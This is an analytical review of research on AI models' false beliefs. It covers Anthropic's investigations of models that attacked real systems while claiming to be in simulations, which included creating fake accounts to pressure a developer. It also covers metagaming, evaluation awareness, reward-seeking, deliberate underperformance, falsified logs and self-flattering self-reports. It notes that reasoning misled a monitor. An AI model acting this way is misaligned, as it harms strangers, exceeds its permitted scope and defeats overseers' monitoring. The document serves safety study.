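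A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and recklessness, but left open how far the models had worked out that the internet was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) replaces the July explanation. Anthropic now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It says it should have avoided strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

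The new account relies partly on resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often with edited evidence, to see what changes. Anthropic also found that the chain of thought could mislead an automated monitor, much as it had misled the company in July. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

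These findings come from Anthropic, the company that built the models. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access for its own investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate METR review published in October, is based solely on an Anthropic risk report from August, so it doesn't check the findings about the incidents.

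### How far the prompt explains the error

Someone told that they are in a sealed simulation has good reason to doubt signs that they are not. A model that trusts its prompt would need several independent clues to conclude otherwise, as would the agent that was 95% confident that a filter read its logs. But security exercises often include realistic details, and a good simulation would copy many features of the internet at once, so the clues are not independent and even hundreds of them might prove little.

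Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. It showed each tool output from the run (what a program or website had returned) to separate instances of the model, without the surrounding context. These instances judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model in its reasoning treated about 1% as signs of the real internet and 72% as part of a simulation, and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

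The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The separate instances had not seen the prompt, which was a legitimate reason for doubt. Anthropic also asked them directly whether the output came from a real system, whereas the 1% counts only what the model wrote without being asked. But the result rules out that Mythos 5 couldn't tell what real systems look like.

The change in the model's answers over time is harder to explain by the prompt. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Around action 70 of 1,881, soon after the model committed to publishing the software, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might do so. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero after action 870, including when the model published the software. The prompt stayed the same while the evidence that the internet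 was real grew.

The drop to near zero followed a compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier record so that a long task fits in the model's memory. After another compaction, around action 1,690, acknowledgement jumped to about 40% and then settled around 30%. The model's answers seem to have depended heavily on how its own summaries described the situation.

Mythos 5 made a similar mistake in a July test run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, in which the internet connection was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried and failed to get harmful code into a stranger's open-source project, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

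iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model concluded that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real". The model still took the developers to be part of the exercise. This kind of error can therefore occur without a misconfigured test, though the misleading prompt may have made it more likely in the earlier incidents.

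Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a model finds an open connection, it learns that the claim about its access is false, but an instruction not to use the internet still applies.

### A guess that is nearly always right in training

Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that calls its surroundings simulated during training will usually be right. Anthropic suggests that this may bias its models toward assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. When that assumption is wrong, it would be an untested error, because training almost never puts the model in a situation where the assumption is false and lowers its score.

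Suppose an agent trains on a million tasks, all simulated. One version assumes that everything is simulated, while another checks first. Both reach the correct conclusion every time, so the score doesn't favour the version that checks, and may slightly favour the other for finishing sooner. Their conclusions differ only when someone connects them to the real internet. Even a training task on a real system would correct the first version only if harming strangers reduced the score.

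Anthropic searched its training records for episodes in which a model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated. These made up about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes and occurred mostly in tasks with mock websites and applications. Some of these tasks had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable. In one episode, the model correctly believed that it was in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and reasoned that this made it acceptable to pay for a ticket with a colleague's card, which it did.

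Within the affected kinds of task, the rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late. This counts against the idea that reward steadily taught the model to excuse bad behaviour in this way. Opus 5 had a higher late rate, 0.21%, but later behaved better than Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the incidents. So these episodes may have little to do with the attacks.

A habit from training could explain why Mythos 5 started out assuming it was in a simulation. It could also explain why separate instances judged the same outputs differently, if the habit applies only during long tasks with tools. A question about one isolated output looks more like a quiz than a training task. But a fixed habit doesn't explain why the model acknowledged possible harm early in the run but not later.

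### Reasoning that favours the task

The models in the four incidents justified their actions differently. Mythos 5 and the internal research model said their environments were simulated. Opus 4.7 said in 89% of its answers that its target was a real company, but in 75% it also claimed to have authorisation. When Anthropic asked who had granted that authorisation, the model always admitted that its actions were not permitted. The early version of Opus 4.6 never called its environment simulated, but it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise.

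Each of these beliefs gave the model a reason to continue, which suggests that the task influenced its conclusions. But the way Anthropic found the incidents could also explain this pattern. It searched for runs in which models had reached real systems, so it would have missed any model that mistook a permitted target for a forbidden one and stopped.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, looked for bias in the UK AISI case by examining the models' arguments. They asked models whether the project's maintainer was a real person and counted 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Every kind they found supported the conclusion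 that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than any other model they tested.

One-sided mistakes could also come from a strong initial assumption, since anyone who is already convinced tends to accept weak arguments for their view. Better evidence comes from cases where the model changed its estimate without learning anything new. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, usually a small one, Anthropic's researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it switched to saying that the environment was certainly simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or limit its actions. In one exchange, it called its 5% estimate that the target was real "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%.

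The model's answers also depended on their stated audience. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read. At least some of its answers therefore did not simply report one stable belief.

The internal research model reasoned for about 50,000 tokens about whether the internet was real. Some of the evidence did point to a simulation, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast. But separate instances of the model judged 66% of the evidence to be a sign of the real internet, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When Anthropic reran this part of the transcript, the model concluded in 75% of the runs that it was in a simulation.

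Anthropic then gave the internal model new instructions that allowed it to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When rerun from the point where it had considered whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns 40% of the time. The model may therefore have convinced itself that the environment was simulated because it saw no acceptable way to stop. The experiment doesn't prove this, because a model with an impossible task might end it when allowed to, whatever it believed.

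Another explanation is momentum, the model's tendency to continue what it has been doing. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. With it, the model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one more turn since, and in 40% after three turns.

Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports similar results from Anthropic's analysis of the UK AISI case. Once the attack had begun, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of reruns, and in 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real. A warning before the attack reportedly worked much better, reducing the share of reruns in which the model began the attack from 83% to 13%. The effect of the warning is less certain, however, because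 Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* instead compares the 83% with rates of 0–13% for three other models.

Momentum can arise without motivated reasoning. Language models learn to continue text, and after hundreds of steps of an attack, another step is a likely continuation. The model's statements that everything was simulated could be part of the same pattern. This would explain why the model ignored later evidence, but not why it lowered its estimate of the risk when researchers pointed out that the estimate was a reason to stop.

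### When a belief changes what the model does

Training can correct a belief only through behaviour that depends on it. If Mythos 5 would have attacked whether or not it thought the target was real, task reward could not have corrected that belief, even if training had punished attacks on real systems. Such training would have changed the behaviour but might not have changed the belief.

Anthropic tested this by restarting Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the software. With added signs of a real system, such as certificate information, the model noted that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. Its rate of acting outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. In one rerun, it wrote that the registry looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

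After Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 no longer uploaded the software by the original route in any rerun, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The table compares this with experiments on the other two models. The rates measure different actions over different numbers of turns, so they can be compared only within one model.

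| Model | What Anthropic added | Reruns in which the model continued |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that it was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Internal research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| Internal research model | A thought that the environment was real | 0% |
| Internal research model | A neutral thought | 86% |
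| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | about 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record of a long-established business | about 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | about 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

These results partly support the July account, since Mythos 5 and the internal model mostly stopped attacking a target once the record left no doubt that it was real. But they also show why Anthropic added recklessness as an explanation. A careful person who thought there was a 10% chance they were attacking a stranger's company would stop and check. Mythos 5 rarely stopped after acknowledging such a chance, and signs that the target was real didn't slow it down, so somewhat more accurate beliefs would probably have changed its actions little.

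The table also shows that the internal model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had presented in July as an encouraging sign, was partly luck. When Anthropic reran the model from the moment it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Opus 4.7 already believed the company was real, so further evidence of this hardly affected its behaviour, but evidence about permission did.

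Järviniemi and colleagues found a larger gap between what a model said and what it did. They edited the summary that Mythos 5 would read after a compaction, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real human unrelated to the test. After about four edits, the model, when asked, usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

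This seems to conflict with the finding that a plain statement stopped Mythos 5. The difference may be due to where the evidence appeared, because Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, while the edits were in a long summary that also described the attack plan. The result is also harder to interpret because another model simulated the outputs that Mythos 5 received after reading the summary, for up to 50 turns. Mythos 5 could have sincerely answered that the maintainer was real and later noticed that the outputs were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often.

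The researchers found that six of the seven remaining models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between what a model said and what it did in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). The other models may have represented the maintainer as real without connecting this to their plan, or the question about harm may have prompted a more cautious answer.

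Anthropic also built a complete simulation of the kind of test that had gone wrong, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every run with such an action, the model had said something was fake. Mythos 5 called the whole environment simulated in 76% of these runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but called the people bots or actors.

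These models really were in a simulation, so the rates don't show how often a model would harm real people because of a false belief. The rates are also probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The perfect match between calling something fake and doing harm has two possible explanations. The belief may have removed the model's reason to hold back, or the model may have produced the claim to justify an action it was going to take anyway.

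Anthropic examined the model's activations with a tool that describes them in words, but this did not resolve the question. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the description contained a sign that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not. Words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" also appeared slightly more often in the activations when the model called its environment simulated than in comparable text. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can invent content. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

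Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation was therefore a poor example of a belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. The claim changed with the question, so it was not very coherent. Evidence could also change the claim without changing what the model did, so the model made limited use of it. The model may have had no settled view, and its words may have reflected whatever part of its context was most prominent.

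### What training changed

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. A classifier flagged milder cases, in which a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it, in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning, 1.7% midway and 2.0% late. For Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the rate stayed between about 2.4% and 2.9%.

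If reward had been strengthening this kind of reasoning, we would expect the rate to rise, and it didn't. But the reasoning didn't disappear either, so training may have put little pressure on it in either direction. The data are also limited because the mix of tasks changed during training and the classifier could detect only reasoning that the model wrote down. Most flagged episodes concerned things like what a test would check, and only 0.5% involved a claim that the situation wasn't real. Anthropic is unsure how closely the mild cases relate to the attacks.

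In a separate evaluation, Anthropic used 12 simulated scenarios to provoke biased reasoning and had another model score it from 1 to 10, with 10 as the worst. Opus 5 improved from an average of about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 at a late stage. Mythos 5 scored about 4, slightly better than several older models that took far fewer severely harmful actions in the simulated security test. Biased reasoning alone therefore cannot explain why Mythos 5 took so many more of those actions.

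Anthropic's experiment with what it calls alignment environments comes closest to identifying a cause. These include ordinary tasks that the developers have made impossible for a legitimate reason, where the model earns reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. A version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning scored about 5.2 for biased reasoning. Further training with more alignment environments reduced this to about 2.8. The released version, trained from the same starting point without the additional environments, scored about 4.1.

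Before release, Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 with early alignment environments. It chose the version without them because staff found it more usable and weak evidence suggested that the environments made models lazy. Anthropic now says that removing them was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

The improvement doesn't mean that training corrected the belief about simulation. Alignment environments are usually simulated too, so a model that says so is usually right, and it loses reward only for pushing past the obstacle. If the drive to finish the task was distorting the model's reasoning, rewarding it for stopping would remove much of that drive, and its reading of the evidence could improve as a side effect. The models may also have learned to write fewer excuses, since the score depends on what they write.

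The newer models' behaviour suggests that more than their wording changed. In the simulated security test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that their surroundings were fake, and even when they did, they caused serious harm less often. But Anthropic didn't isolate the effect of alignment environments on these models, which also differ from Mythos 5 in other ways.

Developers could try to train the belief directly. They know which recorded outputs came from real systems, so they could reward a model for identifying those outputs as real, much as a Brier penalty rewards accurate confidence. Mythos 5 already recognised most real outputs when it saw them alone. Developers would therefore have to ask whether the outputs were real in the middle of a long task, after the model had committed to a plan that depended on the answer.

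## What graders and monitors look for

Anthropic's models lost almost no reward in training by assuming that everything is simulated, because in training that was nearly always true. Beliefs about oversight look different, since a grader decides the score and a model that predicts its grader well can get a higher one. But a model can have at least three beliefs about oversight: whether a grader exists, what it rewards, and whether anyone monitors the model in real use.

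Every attempt in reinforcement learning is graded, so a model that always assumes a grader is present is always right during training and never sees an ungraded attempt that could teach it the difference. What the grader rewards varies from task to task, so a model that guesses wrong about it can lose points. Whether anyone monitors real use doesn't affect an ordinary coding or mathematics score, just as it didn't matter who read the coding agent's logs.

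### Why predicting the grader pays

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a grader that makes "learnable mistakes", meaning that the best guess at the truth differs from the best guess at the grader's verdict. Suppose a model is 90% sure that A is the right answer to a question, but the grader believes a common myth and accepts B 70% of the time and A the other 30%. Answering B earns 0.7 points on average and answering A earns 0.3, so training will favour B. The model gets the same score whether it comes to believe the myth or keeps its correct belief and learns that the grader is wrong.

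There is some evidence that models represent graders, although a model could also score well without any belief about them, for example by habitually running the tests before it submits a program. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites two findings from Anthropic. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads activations found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The drop suggests that this representation helped the model earn reward, although intervening on activations can also disturb other things.

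### Metagaming

In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, an OpenAI study by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (March 2026), applies the word to language models and defines it as reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside the story a task presents. For example, a model is metagaming if it reasons about what hidden tests will check while it fixes a bug. The term is broader than evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and its conclusions can be wrong.

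Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning that aimed only at capability, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in general rose on both kinds of test. The model reasoned about reward more often, considered more possibilities for what the reward depended on, and searched its files for a grader more often. In at least one test, metagaming became more common while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

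The model seems to have thought about tests more often without getting better at recognising them. When researchers showed it transcripts and asked which came from tests, its accuracy did not significantly improve over this period. We would expect this from the argument about task reward. Every attempt was graded, so the model could not raise its score by telling graded attempts from ungraded ones, but it could by working out what the grader rewarded.

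The model also raised the subject mainly when it had a reason to. In one test, researchers told it that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. It reasoned about the evaluation much more often as training went on. There was no such increase when they told it instead that scoring below the threshold would block deployment, which gave it no reason to underperform.

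A follow-up, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, found that the model increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions as capability training progressed.

### Recognising a test but misreading it

A model may know that it is in a test and still be wrong about what the test rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that recognises an alignment test but concludes that the test rewards following instructions, when it should refuse a dangerous request. In another test, a model could follow the developer's instructions only by deceiving someone. According to a discussion of the metagaming study, the model invented various reasons for these instructions, including that its answers must be data for training a deception detector.

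Models also name the wrong tester. METR found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised an evaluation correctly but attributed it to another organisation, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. In five of the alignment tests, the version of o3 that OpenAI studied wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". This could be a score-neutral error, since no score depends on the tester's name, or it could be a quirk of vocabulary, since the model seemed to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation.

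Researchers at Google DeepMind found that misreading a test can accompany worse behaviour. They ran Gemini in three sets of invented scenarios that tempted it to falsify data, cheat at a guessing game or blackmail an executive. When Gemini clearly wrote that the scenario was artificial, it behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall. It behaved better than average when it thought the scenario was a trap or a safety test, and worse when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. In one run it identified "a classic AI ethics test", then manipulated the data anyway and called the task "an incredibly clever puzzle".

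The researchers claim only a correlation between these readings and actions. As with Mythos 5's claims about simulation, the model could have been excusing an action it was already inclined to take. They doubt this because such tests judge what a model does, so an excuse in its reasoning would not help it pass. But a model could learn to produce excuses without planning to use them to pass. In a later discussion, one of the researchers gave better evidence that the belief matters, reporting that telling Gemini it was in an alignment test removed all the unethical behaviour in these scenarios. However, telling it not to cheat in the guessing game didn't fully stop the cheating.

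Training could explain the misreading. Capability training repeatedly rewards a model for finding solutions, so "this is a puzzle to solve" is usually the right guess during that training. If the training includes no alignment tests, nothing penalises the same guess about them, which makes it an untested error. One critic of the Gemini study suggested that capability training makes a model expect puzzles so strongly that the expectation can override clear signs of an alignment test. If so, a model should mistake a larger share of alignment tests for puzzles as capability training proceeds, and developers could check this by testing versions of the model saved during training.

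Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B. They took the 55 harmful requests in a safety dataset that most often led the model to mention being tested, and sampled 500 answers to each. The model complied 57.3% of the time when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities, but 25.2% of the time when it wrote that the user was testing its safety, a difference that a single figure for evaluation awareness would hide.

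### How well models detect tests

In *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from evaluations. The usual measure of accuracy is AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The best results among nine models were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools.

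*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. The two studies used different transcripts, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 doesn't measure progress.

These scores depend on how researchers ask. Li and colleagues picked up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, and found that a fixed set could lower AUROC by as much as 0.08. GPT-5.4 almost never classified transcripts from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but usually did when asked about their origin. Both answers may be reasonable, because a benchmark can consist of realistic work. The scores also depend on where the real transcripts come from. Every model rated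 conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use, so models that appear to detect tests may sometimes be reacting to writing style.

Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, assuming that the models answer honestly. Even a good detector's flags can be mostly wrong in real use, where tests are rare. Suppose a model flags 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations. If half of all conversations are tests, 80% of its flags are correct. If one in a thousand is a test, only 0.4% are. A model that learned how common grading is from reinforcement learning, where everything is graded, would start out greatly overestimating it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 often wrongly concludes that it is in an evaluation, and such an overestimate could contribute to this error.

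Developers can also make tests harder to recognise. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a human annotator rated from 0 to 1 how aware Claude Opus 4.8 was of being tested. The average was 0.53 in 16 ordinary test transcripts and 0.20 in 9 made with a method for increasing realism, though these samples are very small.

### Planting opposite beliefs about the grader

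A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to whether its beliefs about a grader affect what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a method, developed by Apollo Research and OpenAI, that changes the belief and measures the change in behaviour. They use it to measure reward-seeking, the degree to which a model acts on what it believes the grader rewards. One experiment concerns two ways of building a list in Python, a comprehension and a for-loop:

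1. The researchers train one copy of a model on synthetic documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. They train a second copy on documents in which the preferences are reversed.
3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The measure is then:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second copy

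If the documents described only the grader's preference, a model might infer that users wanted the same thing and follow it for their sake. Giving the grader and users conflicting preferences removes this ambiguity. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader's preference.

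The researchers then tested four saved versions of o3 from its capability training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late versions. When the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law against one another, the gaps changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports how often the model broke its promise:

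| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These differences can be read as the points a model would lose by being wrong about the grader. Suppose a real grader gave 1 point for keeping the promise and 0 for breaking it. If the model wrongly believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, the early version would lose 0.16 points per attempt and the late version 0.78. Training therefore has more opportunity to correct a model's beliefs about the grader as the model becomes more reward-seeking.

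The early version broke its promise much less often after either kind of training, perhaps because both sets of documents drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. The o3 results also come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. But the method gave a similar result for models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

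All this shows that models use their beliefs about graders, but not that those beliefs are accurate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* acknowledges that a reward-seeking model can be wrong about whether a grader is present or what it rewards, and argues that further training typically reduces such errors. That is plausible for errors about what the graders in training reward. It is much less plausible for errors about whether a grader is present in real use, because a model that always assumes there is a grader loses no reward in training.

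### Who is watching in real use

The documents in these experiments described a grader used in training, so the results are only indirect evidence about how models think of monitoring after release. OpenAI looked for metagaming in real traffic, and reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two rates aren't comparable. In the confirmed samples, no model showed awareness of the deployment environment.

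A model that rarely writes about monitoring in its reasoning may still have beliefs about it, because it may stop writing them down. OpenAI studied o3's capability training and compared the model at the end of that training with the released version, which had also had safety training. The table gives the share of samples with metagaming and the share with misaligned actions for both versions.

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
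|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

In the log test, the model may have learned to be honest for its own sake, or to reason about oversight without writing it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which. They also warn that penalising metagaming directly could teach a model to hide it. Even written reasoning was hard to follow, because the model came to use words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight outside the story.

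False beliefs about monitoring matter most in a model whose good behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being watched. Such a model may pass every test and then misbehave in real use because it wrongly believes that nobody is watching. It may also behave well for years because it wrongly believes that someone always is, and its developers will then learn little about what it would do if it thought it was unobserved.

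Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in real use into new tests, and then improve their models against those tests. Misbehaviour that nobody catches never enters this process. Over several generations of models, this could favour a model that misbehaves only when nobody is watching, which requires accurate beliefs about monitoring.

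## The system's own values and behaviour

A model that misbehaves only when nobody is watching could believe that it always behaves well. That would be a false belief about its own values, meaning the priorities its choices follow, good or bad. Training rarely compares what a model says about its values with what it does. Some of these beliefs also influence the behaviour they describe, so even an accurate one doesn't show that training corrected anything.

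### Why acts and descriptions come apart

Suppose a coding agent edits the test file in 10% of hard tasks because it can't make its program pass. The grader misses this, so the agent earns reward. When a user asks whether it ever edits tests, the agent says it would never do that.

Training scores the agent's test editing separately from its answer about that editing. The coding reward shapes the editing, and the reward for good conversation, if there is one, shapes the answer. A rater who reads the answer can judge whether it sounds responsible but doesn't know how often the agent edits tests. If raters prefer reassuring answers, the agent's false description of its behaviour is a rewarded error. If no training conversation raises the subject, the description is score-neutral, and the agent will probably repeat what its training text says about AI assistants in general.

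The agent may give an answer about itself without believing it. Most studies of self-knowledge measure models' answers, so they cannot always distinguish a false belief from a misreport.

### Stated values and actual choices

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared stated values with actions in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models first chose between pairs of values in the abstract, then chose actions in dilemmas where the same values conflicted. Each set of choices gives a ranking of values. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they were identical, 0 if unrelated and −1 if reversed, was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. The models' actions were also more consistent than their statements. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude scored 0.76 for its actions across different contexts and 0.55 for its stated values across different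 wordings of the question. Claude's actions therefore followed a fairly stable pattern that its stated values did not match.

Part of this gap may come from the method. A model with no real preference between two values must still name one when the question forces a choice, which adds noise to the ranking. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer the abstract questions neutrally, their stated values agreed much better with their forced choices in concrete scenarios. But when the scenarios also allowed a neutral answer, many models kept choosing "depends" or "equal preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below. So a low correlation is weak evidence that a model misdescribes itself.

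### Whether a model's self-description is about itself

A model might predict its own behaviour well just because it has learned how AI assistants usually behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) therefore asked each model about itself and about "capable AI agents in general", a comparison that most earlier work lacked.

The study used nine sets of tests, covering behaviour such as sycophancy, reward hacking and lying under pressure, on twelve model configurations from six developers. Each set measures the rate of a behaviour under many conditions. For sycophancy, each condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The table shows how well different predictions of these rates correlated with the actual rates.

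| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, averaged, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
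| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Averaging cancels out noise, which gives the averages an unfair advantage, so it is fairer to use one model's answers at a time. These correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models, so they described AI assistants in general about as well as they described the model itself. Often the model had distinctive behaviour that its answers could have described. In tests where agents had to follow a company's policies, up to 97% of the reliably measurable variation was particular to the model. On academic ability the figure was only about 4%, since models mostly do worse on the same subjects.

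Asking models about themselves did change their answers in one way, by making them more flattering. Models gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and they scored their own academic ability higher. These flattering errors suggest distortion, perhaps by raters or by training text in which assistants describe themselves favourably. Blandfort and Pawar think that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text, and that neither pretraining nor training on human preferences rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies.

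If that is right, greater capability should not help much, and the largest models' self-reports were indeed no more accurate than those of smaller models. But the estimate is imprecise, and the difference in correlation could be anywhere from −0.12 to +0.17. Models that recognise a test may also behave better in it than they would elsewhere, which would make an honest self-description look wrong. When models saw the exact questions, their answers contained a little information that other models' behaviour did not provide. This may be real self-knowledge, or the models may have read the questions carefully.

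### When self-knowledge pays

A model that loses points for wrong answers scores higher if it can predict its own errors. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies that trained models to predict whether they would answer a factual question correctly. The studies give some evidence that this ability carries over to new kinds of question. One also tested whether a model predicts its own knowledge better than another model with similar training does. The results were mixed but generally positive.

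Accurate self-knowledge can also earn reward when an agent plans. Suppose an agent can attempt a full repair of a database, worth 1 point, or a partial repair, worth 0.6. It succeeds at 30% of full repairs and 90% of partial ones, so the full repair earns 0.3 points on average and the partial repair 0.54. If the agent believes it succeeds at 70% of full repairs, it will choose them and lose 0.24 points per task. Training on many such tasks would tend to lower this estimate. But any estimate below 54% leads to the right choice, and the agent could learn to prefer partial repairs without any belief about its skill.

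An agent that leaves a check to the end of a long task will lose points if it wrongly expects to do the check. Its beliefs about its own values affect its plans less often. For example, the result of a database task doesn't depend on whether the agent would deceive a user to protect a third party, so the task can't correct the agent's belief about that.

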